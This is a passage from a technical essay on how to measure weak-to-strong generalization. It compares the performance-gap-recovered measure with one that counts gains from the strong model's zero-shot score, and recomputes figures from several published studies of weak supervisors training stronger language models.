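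Apart from the added errors, all the training labels in these experiments were correct. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the student trains on questions like those in the test, but a weak supervisor has got some of the answers wrong. To apply SGR there, researchers replace "Easy" with the student's score S after training on weak labels, and "Hard" with the ceiling C. The zero-shot score Z stays where it was:

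SGR = (S − Z) / (C − Z)

The SGR formula is easy to apply to weak-to-strong training, but the 70% to 100% results may not hold there. A model that has seen only correct answers to easy questions just has to apply what it knows to harder ones, while a student trained on weak labels also has to avoid learning the supervisor's errors. The experiment with added errors isn't a close match either, because it set only how often labels were wrong, and a real supervisor tends to be wrong about particular kinds of question. A weak-to-strong student could easily have a much lower SGR than these models, or a negative one.

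Adapting the measure also removes the weak supervisor's accuracy, W, from the calculation. This was not an issue for Hase and colleagues, who had no weak supervisor. In a weak-to-strong experiment, however, W is part of the result, so researchers who report SGR should also report W.

### A floor that depends on the prompt

Simply asking works only if the person asking has a usable prompt. With the same weights, Llama 2 70B solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems using the step-by-step template and 56.2% using eight solved examples. Eight examples can hardly have taught it school mathematics, so the model could evidently do far more than its zero-shot score suggested. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that their own training taught models entirely new skills either.

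For someone who had only that template, the 51-point improvement was real, and the eight examples were well worth having. But another instruction might have achieved much of it without any labels. A floor this low would also flatter a poor supervisor. Suppose a supervisor solves 35% of the problems and its student solves 30%. With a zero-shot score of 4.8% and a ceiling of 56.2%, SGR would be 0.49, although the student does worse than its supervisor and far worse than the same model with eight correct examples. (Hase and colleagues did check whether their examples taught only the answer format, and concluded that they did more than that.)

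Choosing a prompt can also introduce supervision unnoticed. The researchers sensibly chose prompts that had worked well in earlier studies, but people could tell that those prompts worked well only by comparing the model's answers with correct ones. For a task that no human can grade, nobody would know which prompt was best.

Pretraining leakage is a limited problem for this argument. Hase and colleagues could not check whether the test questions had appeared in the models' training data, and Qwen-72B seemed to have trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning. If so, its unsupervised score on StrategyQA is higher than it would be on a new task of the same difficulty. That doesn't matter to a company deciding whether to pay for labels on StrategyQA, because the model can answer the questions either way. It matters a lot to a researcher who wants to predict how much supervision will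 help future models on tasks that no human has done.

### Copying that the measure can miss

The main drawback of counting from Z is that copying the supervisor no longer gets a fixed score. As the earlier example of a perfect copy showed, copying can look like success when the supervisor is more accurate than the prompted model. If the prompted model is more accurate, however, a perfect copy gets a negative SGR. With the ARC scores and the imaginary 70% supervisor, it would be −13.1/6.8, or about −1.9, which is clearly a bad result. Hase and colleagues chose their floor because their prompted strong models did better than supervised weaker ones. Under those conditions the objection is much weaker, since a student has to score well above its supervisor to reach an SGR of zero.

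Partial copying is harder to detect. In the same example, a student that scores 86% has an SGR of 0.43. It may have gained 2.9 points and learned no errors, or it may have gained 6 points by understanding the task better and lost 3.1 by adopting some of its supervisor's mistakes. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to compare the student's answers, question by question, with the supervisor's and with the strong model's answers before training.

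## How changing the floor changes the measured gain

PGR and SGR use the same student and ceiling and differ only in the floor, so anyone who knows W, Z and C can convert one into the other. The conversion shows when a positive gain turns negative and why SGR is usually harder to measure precisely.

### Converting one measure into the other

Start by treating the prompted strong model as if it were a student, and calculate its PGR. Call the result z:

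z = (Z − W) / (C − W)

z is the PGR of the strong model before anyone trains it on the task. It is negative if the prompted model scores below the weak supervisor, 0 if the model matches the supervisor, and 1 if prompting alone brings the model to the ceiling.

The rest is a short derivation from the definitions, not a published result:

1. Subtracting z from PGR cancels W in the numerator, so PGR − z = (S − Z) / (C − W).
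2. Subtracting z from 1 gives 1 − z = (C − Z) / (C − W).
3. Dividing PGR − z by 1 − z cancels C − W and leaves (S − Z) / (C − Z), which is SGR.

So:

SGR = (PGR − z) / (1 − z)

The formula is meaningful as long as the ceiling is above both floors. In that case, 1 − z is positive, and SGR is negative exactly when PGR is below z. A student that scores above W but below Z has a positive PGR and a negative SGR.

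It may be easier to think about what the student failed to recover. Its distance from the ceiling, C − S, is the same whichever floor the researcher chooses. PGR compares that distance with C − W, and SGR compares it with C − Z. If Z is higher than W, the same shortfall is a larger share of a smaller gap, so SGR is lower than PGR. If Z is lower than W, SGR is higher. (For a student that beats the ceiling, the order reverses.)

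Here are three invented sets of scores, in per cent:

| W | Z | S | C | z | PGR | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 74 | 85 | 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 75 | 78 | 85 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 50 | 70 | 80 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The student that scores 74% beats its supervisor by 14 points and recovers more than half of the gap. But it scores one point lower than the same model with a prompt, so its SGR is slightly negative.

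If better training raises this student's score by four points, to 78%, its PGR rises by 0.16 and its SGR by 0.40, because PGR divides the four points by a gap of 25 points and SGR divides them by a gap of 10.

In the last row, the prompted model scores below the supervisor. SGR is higher than PGR because ten of the student's 20 points above Z only bring it up to the supervisor's level. Measuring from the zero-shot score therefore isn't always stricter.

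### When the floor changes which method wins

On one dataset with one supervisor, W, Z and C are the same for every training method. SGR then rises linearly with PGR, so both measures rank the methods in the same order. To find which method works best in that setting, a reader can use either measure or just compare the students' accuracies.

This does not hold for averages over several datasets. Suppose two methods are each tested on two datasets. The weak supervisor scores 60% on both datasets. Z is 50% and C is 80% on the first dataset, and Z is 75% and C is 85% on the second.

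| | S on first dataset | S on second dataset | Average PGR | Average SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 74% | 75% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Method B | 70% | 78% | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Method A wins on PGR and method B wins on SGR, so the choice of floor decided the winner. Averaging SGR gives more weight to the second dataset, because prompting already does well there and each further point is a larger share of the remaining gap. Neither weighting is obviously right, though a researcher interested in what labels add where prompting is already good might prefer SGR's.

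The same thing can happen when researchers compare models of different sizes, since z usually differs between them. In the earlier example of code reviewers whose labels had no effect, PGR was equal to z, and both rose from 0.25 to 0.6 between generations of models.

PGR can rank a weak supervisor higher even though it produces a worse student. Suppose a strong model has a zero-shot score of 60% and a ceiling of 80%. One supervisor scores 50% and produces a student that scores 70%, while another scores 68% and produces a student that scores 75%. PGR is 20/30, or 0.67, for the first supervisor and 7/12, or 0.58, for the second, because the second supervisor's higher score raises the floor. SGR is 0.50 for the first and 0.75 for the second. With a fixed prompt, the zero-shot score and the ceiling don't depend on the supervisor, so SGR always ranks supervisors by their students' scores.

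Li and Cai prove a related result for a gain defined as a plain difference, the error of the combined weak labels minus the error of the student trained on them. Choosing how much to trust each supervisor by maximising this gain can produce a student arbitrarily worse than the best one available. A bad supervisor leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a large gain over it can be a poor reason to use it.

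### How errors in the floor affect the result

The higher floor has a cost in stability. Take the student that scores 78%, with W = 60%, Z = 75% and C = 85%. For small errors, the change in each measure per point of error in its floor is:

- for SGR, (C − S) / (C − Z)² = 7/100, or 0.07
- for PGR, (C − S) / (C − W)² = 7/625, or about 0.011

SGR is 1 / (1 − z)² times as sensitive to its floor as PGR is to its own. This factor is 6.25 when z is 0.6 and 100 when z is 0.9, so SGR becomes much less stable as the prompted model approaches the ceiling.

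In this example, a one-point error in the student's score, S, changes SGR by 0.10 and PGR by 0.04, while a one-point error in C changes either measure by only about 0.03.

Suppose the researcher tests every model on 1,000 questions. The sampling error on each accuracy is between about 1.1 and 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 0.72 ± 0.13 for PGR and 0.30 ± 0.3 for SGR. The researcher could be confident that the student scored higher than its supervisor, but not that it scored higher than the strong model did zero-shot.

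Part of this imprecision comes from the smaller difference being measured. The student is 18 points above its supervisor but only 3 points above the prompted model, and a 3-point difference takes more data to establish, whatever formula the researcher uses. Dividing by a small and uncertain gap adds further imprecision.

Hase and colleagues' confidence intervals for SGR are wide for the same kind of reason. On hard GSM8K questions, their result was 0.79 ± 0.60, from 333 test questions. On hard ARC questions, the interval was ± 0.10 when they defined difficulty by school grade and ± 0.36 when they used an expert rating. They list 1,588 test questions for both, so the width of the interval evidently depends on more than the number of test questions.

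Testing on more questions also doesn't remove the effect of the choice of prompt. If a better prompt raises Z from 75% to 80%, the SGR of the same 78% student falls from 0.30 to −0.40, while its PGR stays at 0.72. A confidence interval calculated with the old prompt would not reflect this possible change, because it accounts for the choice of questions but not the prompt's wording.

A published SGR is therefore a statement about one prompt, and it can go out of date without anyone repeating the training.

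### Very small gaps

Both measures can produce absurd numbers when the ceiling is close to the floor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), for example, the weak model scored 67.71% on a dataset of Amazon reviews and the strong ceiling was 69.42%. One of the students, trained with a Bayesian method for combining three weak supervisors, scored 63.23%, which gave a published PGR of −262.76%.

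The student scored 4.48 points below the weak model, which is bad but not catastrophic. Because the ceiling was only 1.71 points above the weak model, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was −4.48/1.71, or about −262%. It would have been about −203% if the ceiling had been half a point higher, and about −370% if it had been half a point lower.

The same Bayesian method lost more accuracy, 7.27 points, with a larger strong model and reviews from unfamiliar reviewers. PGR there was only −78% because the gap was 9.32 points, so ranking these failures by PGR would put them in the wrong order.

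Small gaps also exaggerate successes. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN, their method for learning during training how much to trust each weak supervisor, improved PGR on text classification under distribution shift by an average of 57% over the best alternative. They report a 1.4% improvement in accuracy, and RAVEN's average lead in the five comparisons behind these figures is less than one percentage point. The 57% is a relative improvement in a ratio, so it is two steps removed from the number of questions the student got right. To their credit, Jeon and colleagues print the accuracies beside every PGR.

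One extreme value can also dominate an average. If three datasets each have a PGR of 0.5 and a fourth has −2.63, the mean is −0.28, which isn't close to any of them. The median is 0.5, but it doesn't reflect the poor result on the fourth. EleutherAI cut some extremely low PGRs off one of its graphs, understandably, because including them would have compressed the rest.

When the floor is above the ceiling, PGR stops making sense. Guo and Yang (2024) report such a case in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, with Mistral-7B supervising Llama 3 8B. On HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset, the weak supervisor scored 89.4% and the strong ceiling was 89.1%. An ordinarily trained student scored 86.6%, below both, yet its PGR would be −2.8/−0.3, or about +9.3. Another student, trained only on the labels the supervisor seemed most certain about, scored 90.0%, above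 both, but its PGR would be −2.

Guo and Yang call PGR invalid in this situation and leave those cells of their table blank. They did calculate it on GSM8K, because the ceiling of 12.6% was one point above the same supervisor's 11.6%. The ordinary student scored 9.2%, for a PGR of −2.432. A student trained with more weight on reliable labels scored 12.4%. That is only 0.8 points above the supervisor, but the resulting PGR of 0.847 makes the recovery look excellent.

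SGR has the same problem when Z is close to C or above it. This could happen if prompting works very well or the training recipe for the ceiling is poor. Suppose the prompted model scores 86%, the model trained on correct labels scores 85%, and the student scores 84%. SGR would be −2/−1, or +2, even though the student is worse than both. A researcher should leave SGR blank in such a case and investigate why correct labels didn't help.

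### Ways to make the unsupervised floor explicit

There are several ways to include the zero-shot score in a result, and they don't all require replacing PGR. For the examples used so far, they give:

| Measure | W 60, Z 75, S 74, C 85 | W 60, Z 75, S 78, C 85 | W 60, Z 50, S 70, C 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| S − Z | −1 point | +3 points | +20 points |
| Untrained model's PGR, then the student's | 0.60, then 0.56 | 0.60, then 0.72 | −0.50, then 0.50 |
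| Gap recovered from the higher of W and Z | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

SGR, the measure from Hase and colleagues, leaves out the weak supervisor's score (W), so readers can't tell whether the student beat its supervisor. It also doesn't show the size of the gap, so an SGR of 0.5 could mean a gain of half a point of accuracy or of 20 points.

A measure similar to SGR is already used outside weak-to-strong experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents search for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small models. They scored each method by the "closed fraction", which is (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline). The baseline is the model's score before that training, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A method that makes the model worse gets a negative fraction.

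Using a perfect score as the ceiling makes the denominator larger and removes the error in C. For the student that improves from 75% to 78%, the closed fraction is 3/25, or 0.12, and a one-point error in Z changes it by about 0.035, half as much as it changes SGR. But the model may be unable to reach 100%. If training on correct labels only gets it to 85%, the closed fraction is 0.40 even with perfect supervision, so a low value could result from bad labels or from the model's limits.

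Chen and colleagues then take the geometric mean of the closed fractions over three to five benchmarks. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero. This suits their aim of discouraging methods that fix one benchmark and neglect another. It would be a harsh summary of weak-to-strong results, because fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 would give zero, the same score as three failures.

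**The plain difference, S − Z,** is the simplest measure that follows from the algebra. It needs no ceiling, so it doesn't require training a model on correct labels, though testing still requires correct answers. A small gap can't inflate it, and its unit is easy to understand. But it doesn't show how much room there was to improve, which makes it hard to compare across datasets. A gain of three points is modest if training on correct labels would have added ten, but it is most of the possible gain if that training would have added four.

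**Reporting the untrained model's PGR beside the student's** keeps the usual scale and shows where on it the student started. Wen and colleagues charted the PGR and standard error of their optimised zero-shot prompt beside those of four trained methods. A reader can compare the two PGRs directly or convert the student's to SGR with the formula above.

This display is more stable than SGR when the prompted model is close to the ceiling. The difference between the two values is (S − Z) / (C − W), so the denominator stays large as long as the supervisor is well below the ceiling. In the example with the 78% student, the difference is 0.12, and a one-point error in Z changes it by only 0.04. But like PGR, the display doesn't show the raw accuracies, and it becomes useless when W is close to C, even if Z is far below both. Readers also have to compare the two values themselves, and a PGR of 0.56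 looks like a success to anyone who misses the 0.60 next to it.

**Counting from the higher of W and Z** is the suggestion from the earlier code-review example. When the student and both floors are below the ceiling, the result is the lower of PGR and SGR. A student gets a positive score only if it beats both W and Z. A perfect copy of the supervisor can therefore never score above zero, which solves the main problem with SGR.

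Using the higher of the weak supervisor's score (W) and the strong model's zero-shot score (Z) as the floor has less obvious drawbacks. The floor may be W for small strong models and Z for large ones, so a graph of the results could bend where the floor switches, for reasons unrelated to training. Readers also can't tell from a single number which floor the researcher used. And the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. If W and Z are both really 70% and the researcher measures each on 1,000 questions with independent errors, the higher one will be about 0.8 points above 70% on average. The measured gain will therefore be slightly too low when the two scores are close.

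Publishing all four raw scores with their errors gives readers the most information. They can calculate any of the other measures, check for small gaps, and replace Z if they find a better prompt. Guo and Yang already print W, S and C next to PGR, as do Jeon and colleagues, so adding Z would take only one more row or column. However, four scores for each of 22 datasets and several model sizes make a large table, and people will still want a summary.

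Even four scores with separate error bars don't show how often two models differ on the same test questions, which affects the uncertainty in the gain. Suppose a student gets 780 of 1,000 questions right and the prompted model gets 750. If the student is right on 40 questions that the prompted model misses, and wrong on 10 that it gets right, the 95% interval for the difference is about 3 ± 1.4 points. If those counts are instead 180 and 150, all four scores stay the same, but the interval is about 3 ± 3.6 points and the improvement could be noise.

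Hase and colleagues handled this with a paired bootstrap. They repeatedly drew a random sample of test questions, with replacement, and calculated all three accuracies in SGR on the same sample. They also resampled the five training runs, separately for easy and hard training data. After 100,000 rounds, the spread of the results gave them an interval for SGR that accounted for the shared questions. The same procedure works for S − Z, and is probably more useful there when the gap is small. It requires saving every model's answer to every question, and releasing those answers would let other researchers calculate the interval for whichever floor they prefer.

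## Where the strong model's unsupervised score lies in published experiments

The choice of floor matters most when the strong model's zero-shot score, Z, is above the weak supervisor's score, W, because a student can then have a positive PGR and a negative SGR. Few papers report both scores, and in those that do, Z is sometimes far above W and sometimes far below it.

### Prompting in the GPT-4 family

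Burns and colleagues tested prompting because they saw a possible simple explanation for their high PGRs: the strong models might already solve many of the tasks when someone just asks. They picked seven representative language datasets, wrote a prompt for each, and plotted average accuracy against the size of the strong model. Their curves use different labels, which is easy to miss:

| Curve | Labels | Which score it gives |
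|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | Z |
| Five examples in the prompt | Correct | Neither floor nor ceiling |
| Finetuning | Correct | C |
| Five examples in the prompt | Weak supervisor's | S, for a prompted student |
| Ordinary finetuning | Weak supervisor's | S |
| Finetuning with the confidence loss | Weak supervisor's | S |

Prompting improved sharply for the largest models, with or without examples. At that size, prompting with five correct examples rivalled finetuning on many of the tasks. Burns and colleagues don't make that claim for zero-shot prompting, so the result doesn't show that the zero-shot score, Z, was close to the ceiling.

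It does suggest that Z was well above the smallest supervisors' scores for the largest students, who also had the most impressive PGRs. But Burns and colleagues describe the trends without giving accuracies, so SGR can't be calculated from their text. An average over seven datasets could also hide some on which Z was below W.

The labels on the examples in the prompt affected the largest models' accuracy. Accuracy was lower with a weak supervisor's labels than with correct ones, and it rose when the supervisor was better.

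### Students that fall below their own starting point

The clearest published case of a gain that changes sign comes from mathematics. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used small Qwen2.5 models as teachers. These teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems at length. Larger Qwen2.5 models without that training learned to imitate the teachers' written solutions to competition problems.

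Yuan and colleagues measured the result with the "reasoning gap recovered", which uses the PGR formula with W as the teacher's score and C as the student's score after reinforcement learning on correct answers. They also report the untrained student's score, so a reader can calculate SGR.

The table covers students that trained on all of the teacher's solutions, right or wrong. The scores are percentages of problems solved. Yuan and colleagues published the PGR values, and the SGR values are recomputed from their scores.

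| Student | Teacher | Test | W | Z | S | C | PGR | SGR (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B | 0.5B | MATH | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 80.2 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Math-7B | 0.5B | OlympiadBench | 9.8 | 25.6 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
| Math-7B | 0.5B | Minerva | 9.9 | 13.6 | 26.8 | 38.2 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Math-7B | 0.5B | AMC | 22.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 57.5 | 0.36 | −0.29 |
| Math-7B | 1.5B | MATH | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
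| Math-7B | 1.5B | OlympiadBench | 20.7 | 25.6 | 34.8 | 42.4 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Math-7B | 1.5B | Minerva | 21.3 | 13.6 | 37.5 | 38.2 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Math-7B | 1.5B | AMC | 27.5 | 40.0 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 14B | 1.5B | MATH | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 80.6 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 14B | 7B | MATH | 77.8 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 14B | 7B | AMC | 65.0 | 35.0 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

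In the first row, the student scores almost 20 points higher than its teacher and recovers 41% of the gap. However, its accuracy fell from 60.2% before training on the teacher's solutions to 52.0% afterwards, which is 41 fewer problems solved out of 500. This drop of 8.2 points is more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably not noise. The AMC loss of 5 points is only two problems out of 40 and means very little by itself.

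A teacher that scores below Z can still improve the student. On Minerva, the 0.5B teacher solved fewer problems than the untrained student, yet training on its solutions roughly doubled the student's score. The 1.5B teacher was also slightly worse than the untrained student on MATH, and training on its solutions raised the student's score by 11 points. When Z is above W, PGR includes a lead the student had before training, but the labels may still have helped.

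The abstract's headline figure, a recovery of close to 94%, comes from a different version of the method. The 1.5B teacher still supervised the 7B student, but Yuan and colleagues kept only the solutions that ended in the correct answer. The student then reached 79.0% on MATH, a recovery of 0.94 whether measured from W or Z, because the two are so close. With the 0.5B teacher, the same filter raised the student's score from 52.0% to 69.2%, well above its untrained score. The filter requires knowing the correct answers, so neither result shows what weak supervision achieves alone.

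The bottom two rows show the opposite problem, with W as the higher floor and PGR as the unstable measure. On MATH, the 7B teacher scored within three points of the 14B student's ceiling, while the untrained student scored 15.6 points below the teacher. Yuan and colleagues report 80.0% in one table and 78.8% in another for what appears to be the same trained student. Using the lower score would cut PGR from 0.79 to 0.36 but SGR only from 0.97 to 0.90.

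On AMC the teacher scored above the ceiling, so PGR fails in the way described earlier. The student solved fewer problems than both its teacher and the ceiling model, but its published recovery is 150%. Another version of the student, trained on the filtered solutions, solved two more problems but had a lower recovery of 50%. Guo and Yang left such cells blank, which seems wiser than reporting a percentage.

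### Low zero-shot scores

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) report the opposite for an older base model, Llama 2 70B. They finetuned each of three small models on correct solutions to mathematics problems, then had it write solutions to train the large model. They tested on GSM8K and the much harder MATH.

The strong model's zero-shot score came from two prompts. The first asked the model to think step by step, and the second asked for a final answer. The model solved 18.35% of GSM8K and 7.2% of MATH this way, compared with 12.36% and 6.4% without the instruction to think step by step.

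Yang and colleagues don't list the ceiling beside these scores, but it can be calculated from their published PGRs. In this table, ≈ marks a score calculated from a PGR, and all SGR values are recomputed. S is the score after ordinary finetuning on all of the weak model's solutions.

| Test | Supervisor | W | Z | S | C | PGR | SGR (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 25.2 | 18.4 | 29.0 | ≈72.0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
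| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 33.8 | 18.4 | 42.4 | ≈72.0 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 18.4 | 61.3 | ≈72.0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| MATH | Llama 2 7B | ≈4.4 | 7.2 | ≈5.8 | ≈17.8 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| MATH | Gemma 2B | 11.6 | 7.2 | 10.0 | ≈17.8 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MATH | Mistral 7B | ≈13.6 | 7.2 | 14.4 | ≈17.8 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

On GSM8K, Z is below every supervisor's score, so measuring gains from Z makes the students look better. The Mistral row is the most misleading. Its SGR is high, at 0.80, but 41 of the student's 43 points above Z only bring it level with its supervisor.

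Yang and colleagues found that PGR varied between supervisors without giving meaningful insight, and they used accuracy in the main text instead. On GSM8K, for example, student performance and SGR both rose as the supervisors improved, but PGR rose from 0.08 to 0.22 and then fell to 0.15.

On MATH, Llama 2 7B's student has a small positive PGR and a negative SGR, while Gemma's student has a negative PGR and a positive SGR. Neither sign difference is strong evidence. Llama 2 7B's student scores seven questions out of 500 below Z, which is less than one standard error. Gemma's student scores eight questions below its supervisor and 14 above Z.

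The 18% score may not fairly reflect what Llama 2 70B could do on GSM8K without training. Hase and colleagues got 4.8% from the same model with their own step-by-step template, and 56.2% with eight correct examples. Yang and colleagues put four of Gemma's solutions in the prompt, without checking whether they were right, and the same model solved 56.5% of the problems. A different choice of four raised this to 64.1%.

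Like Hase and colleagues' examples, these four solutions probably brought out an ability the model already had, since Gemma itself gets only a quarter of the problems right. Yet finetuning on thousands of Gemma's solutions produced a student that solved only 29.0%, which is 10.7 points above Z and 27 points below the same model's score with four of those solutions in its prompt.

Prompting with weak examples uses examples from the supervisor, so its score isn't an unsupervised baseline. Still, it takes little compute, and any finetuning method ought to beat it. Yang and colleagues kept the questions on which Gemma and the prompted strong model reached the same final answer, then finetuned the strong model on those solutions. After two rounds, the best student solved 60.1%, which is an SGR of 0.78 measured from Z but only 3.6 points better than prompting with the original four examples.

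Yang and colleagues left the strong model's zero-shot score, Z, out of their main results because it was so much lower than the score with weak examples. They interpret the low Z as a sign that the model was not yet showing its abilities, as their hypothesis about strong models predicts. That is reasonable, but it means that a large gain from Z on this task is weak evidence of how good the supervision was.

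In the Qwen experiments, the untrained 7B student scored 14.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on the 1.5B teacher's solutions, it scored 31.8%, which is 17.7 points above its earlier score but only about 7 points above guessing.

### Papers that leave out a score

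Three more papers are relevant but don't report all four scores. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used small instruction-trained models to supervise large base models on mathematics. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary image classifiers to supervise CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) had the weak model criticise the strong model's answers instead of labelling anything.

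| Experiment | W | Z | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues: Llama 3, GSM8K | ≈74.8 | Not reported | 75.2 | ≈80.4 | 0.07 |
| Shi and colleagues: DeepSeek, GSM8K | ≈48.4 | Not reported | 62.4 | ≈75.7 | 0.51 |
| Shi and colleagues: DeepSeek, MATH | ≈11.4 | Not reported | 16.8 | ≈19.6 | 0.66 |
| Li and colleagues: clip art | 67.2 | Not reported | 73.1 | 74.3 | 0.84 (recomputed) |
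| Li and colleagues: infographics | 31.7 | Not reported | 46.1 | 50.8 | 0.75 (recomputed) |
| Li and colleagues: quick drawings | 46.7 | Not reported | 48.0 | 49.9 | 0.39 (recomputed) |
| Jin and colleagues: AIME | 40.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 | Not reported | – |
| Jin and colleagues: GPQA Diamond | Not reported | 50.5 | 52.0 | Not reported | – |

The first three rows are for students finetuned in the ordinary way, and ≈ again marks scores calculated from published PGRs. The table omits Llama 3's results on MATH because the accuracies Shi and colleagues give in their text don't match their PGRs.

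Shi and colleagues note that a small instruction-trained model may beat a larger base model of the same family, and give Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3 70B as an example. If this is true of those two models, the strong model's zero-shot score (Z) was below the weak supervisor's score (W) in their experiments, but they don't report a score for the base 70B model.

For an ordinary student, SGR depends heavily on the missing unsupervised score, Z. The Llama 3 student's SGR on GSM8K could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.94 if Z was between 0 and the supervisor's 74.8%.

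The choice of baseline matters much less for Shi and colleagues' best students, some of which have PGRs above 100%. Shi and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from the weak model and finetuned the strong model on the questions where most answers agreed. The finetuned model then answered the remaining questions, and they kept its answers where it was consistent enough. Finally, they finetuned the original strong model on both sets. On GSM8K, this raised Llama 3 to 81.5%, a PGR of 121%.

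This student's SGR would be between 1.01 and 1.21 for any Z between 0 and W, so the choice of floor makes little difference. The highest PGR in the paper is 1.34, for a DeepSeek student on MATH after another round of the same process. That student beat the ceiling by 2.8 points, or 14 questions. Some of the gain should also be attributed to the strong model, which wrote the added solutions itself.

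Unlike the DINO networks in the OpenAI experiments, CLIP can classify images without further training, so it has a proper zero-shot score. It turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, which lets a researcher compare a picture with "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and so on, and pick the closest match.

Li and colleagues' method starts from this classifier. They represent each of 345 categories by CLIP's embedding of its caption, then adjust the embeddings to fit the weak model's predictions. Testing the student just before the first adjustment would have given Z. They report the weak models' accuracies and the student's final accuracies, but no zero-shot score.

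Another of their experiments suggests that the strong model's unsupervised score might have been high. On clip art, they tried five weak supervisors with accuracies from 51.3% to 69.5%, but the resulting students all scored between 71.8% and 72.5%.

| Weak supervisor | W | S | PGR (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CvT-13 | 51.3 | 71.9 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-18 | 55.2 | 72.3 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-26 | 57.2 | 71.8 | 0.86 |
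| ResNet-34 | 60.0 | 72.1 | 0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 69.5 | 72.5 | 0.63 |

A zero-shot score a little below 72% would explain this, but so would a method that is good at ignoring errors, as Li and colleagues say theirs is. Other students in the same comparison, which learned the wording of the captions from the weak labels, also started from CLIP's knowledge of the category names. Their scores still ranged from 61.0% to 67.7% with ordinary training, so a good starting point evidently doesn't stop a student from following its supervisor. The flat scores are therefore a reason to find out Z, but they don't show what it is.

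The quick drawings are an exception that fits either explanation. Li and colleagues mention that CLIP's zero-shot ability is lower on these drawings, probably because it was trained on few similar pictures. Their method gained only 1.3 points over the weak supervisor, and a simpler method that trained a new classifier on CLIP's image features did slightly better.

### Weak critics compared with the strong model alone

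Jin and colleagues ask whether the weak model's help improves on what the strong model does alone, which is what a zero-shot floor is meant to show. In their first experiments, they do not train the strong model. It answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it.

On 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the weak model (Qwen3 1.7B) solved 40.0% alone and the strong model (Qwen3 8B) solved 71.7%. With the weak model's criticism, the strong model solved 75.0%, which is 35 points above the weak model but only 3.3 points, or two problems, above the strong model alone.

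The gain on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, was also small, at 1.5 points, when the strong model had one attempt. It was larger when the model had sixteen attempts and Jin and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. The strong model (Phi-4, 14 billion parameters) then solved 83.8% of the questions alone and 90.4% with criticism. But someone would still need to pick out a right answer from the sixteen, and each attempt with criticism includes an extra answer from the strong model.

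The same study also tested the effect of bad criticism. It looked for a critique that had led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and reused it for the other attempts at the same question. With four attempts, this lowered the score on GPQA Diamond from 74.8% to 68.2%. The strong model scored higher alone than with these critiques at two, four, eight and sixteen attempts, though by less than one point at eight and sixteen. Even a randomly chosen critique led to slightly lower scores than no critique at two and four attempts.

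Jin and colleagues needed the correct answers to find the worst critiques, so these results don't describe typical supervision. They do show that bad advice can, without training, lower a strong model's score below its unaided level.

IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, gave a different result. With sixteen attempts, the strong model satisfied 77.8% of the prompts alone, 90.8% with ordinary criticism and 88.0% with the worst criticism. Criticism chosen for being harmful seems unlikely to have produced a 10-point gain by itself. The chance to revise may account for much of the gain, and a prompt that said "check your answer" might have produced some of it. Jin and colleagues didn't test the strong model criticising itself, so its single unrevised answer may be too low a baseline.

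In later experiments, the researchers trained the strong model to answer as it would after useful criticism, and reported its accuracy starting before the first update. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and mostly stayed near there. On GPQA questions outside the Diamond set, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% and then fell to 39.3%, so the peak alone would overstate the benefit. The researchers kept only critiques that led to correct revised answers, so the training required correct answers as well as a weak critic.

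### Model size, earlier training and the kind of task

A bigger strong model doesn't guarantee a zero-shot score above the weak supervisor's score. Prompting improved drastically at the largest sizes in the GPT-4 family, but in the Qwen experiments the untrained 7B, 14B and 32B students scored almost the same on MATH (60.2%, 62.2% and 60.4%). The 7B model is specialised in mathematics, which probably hides some effect of size.

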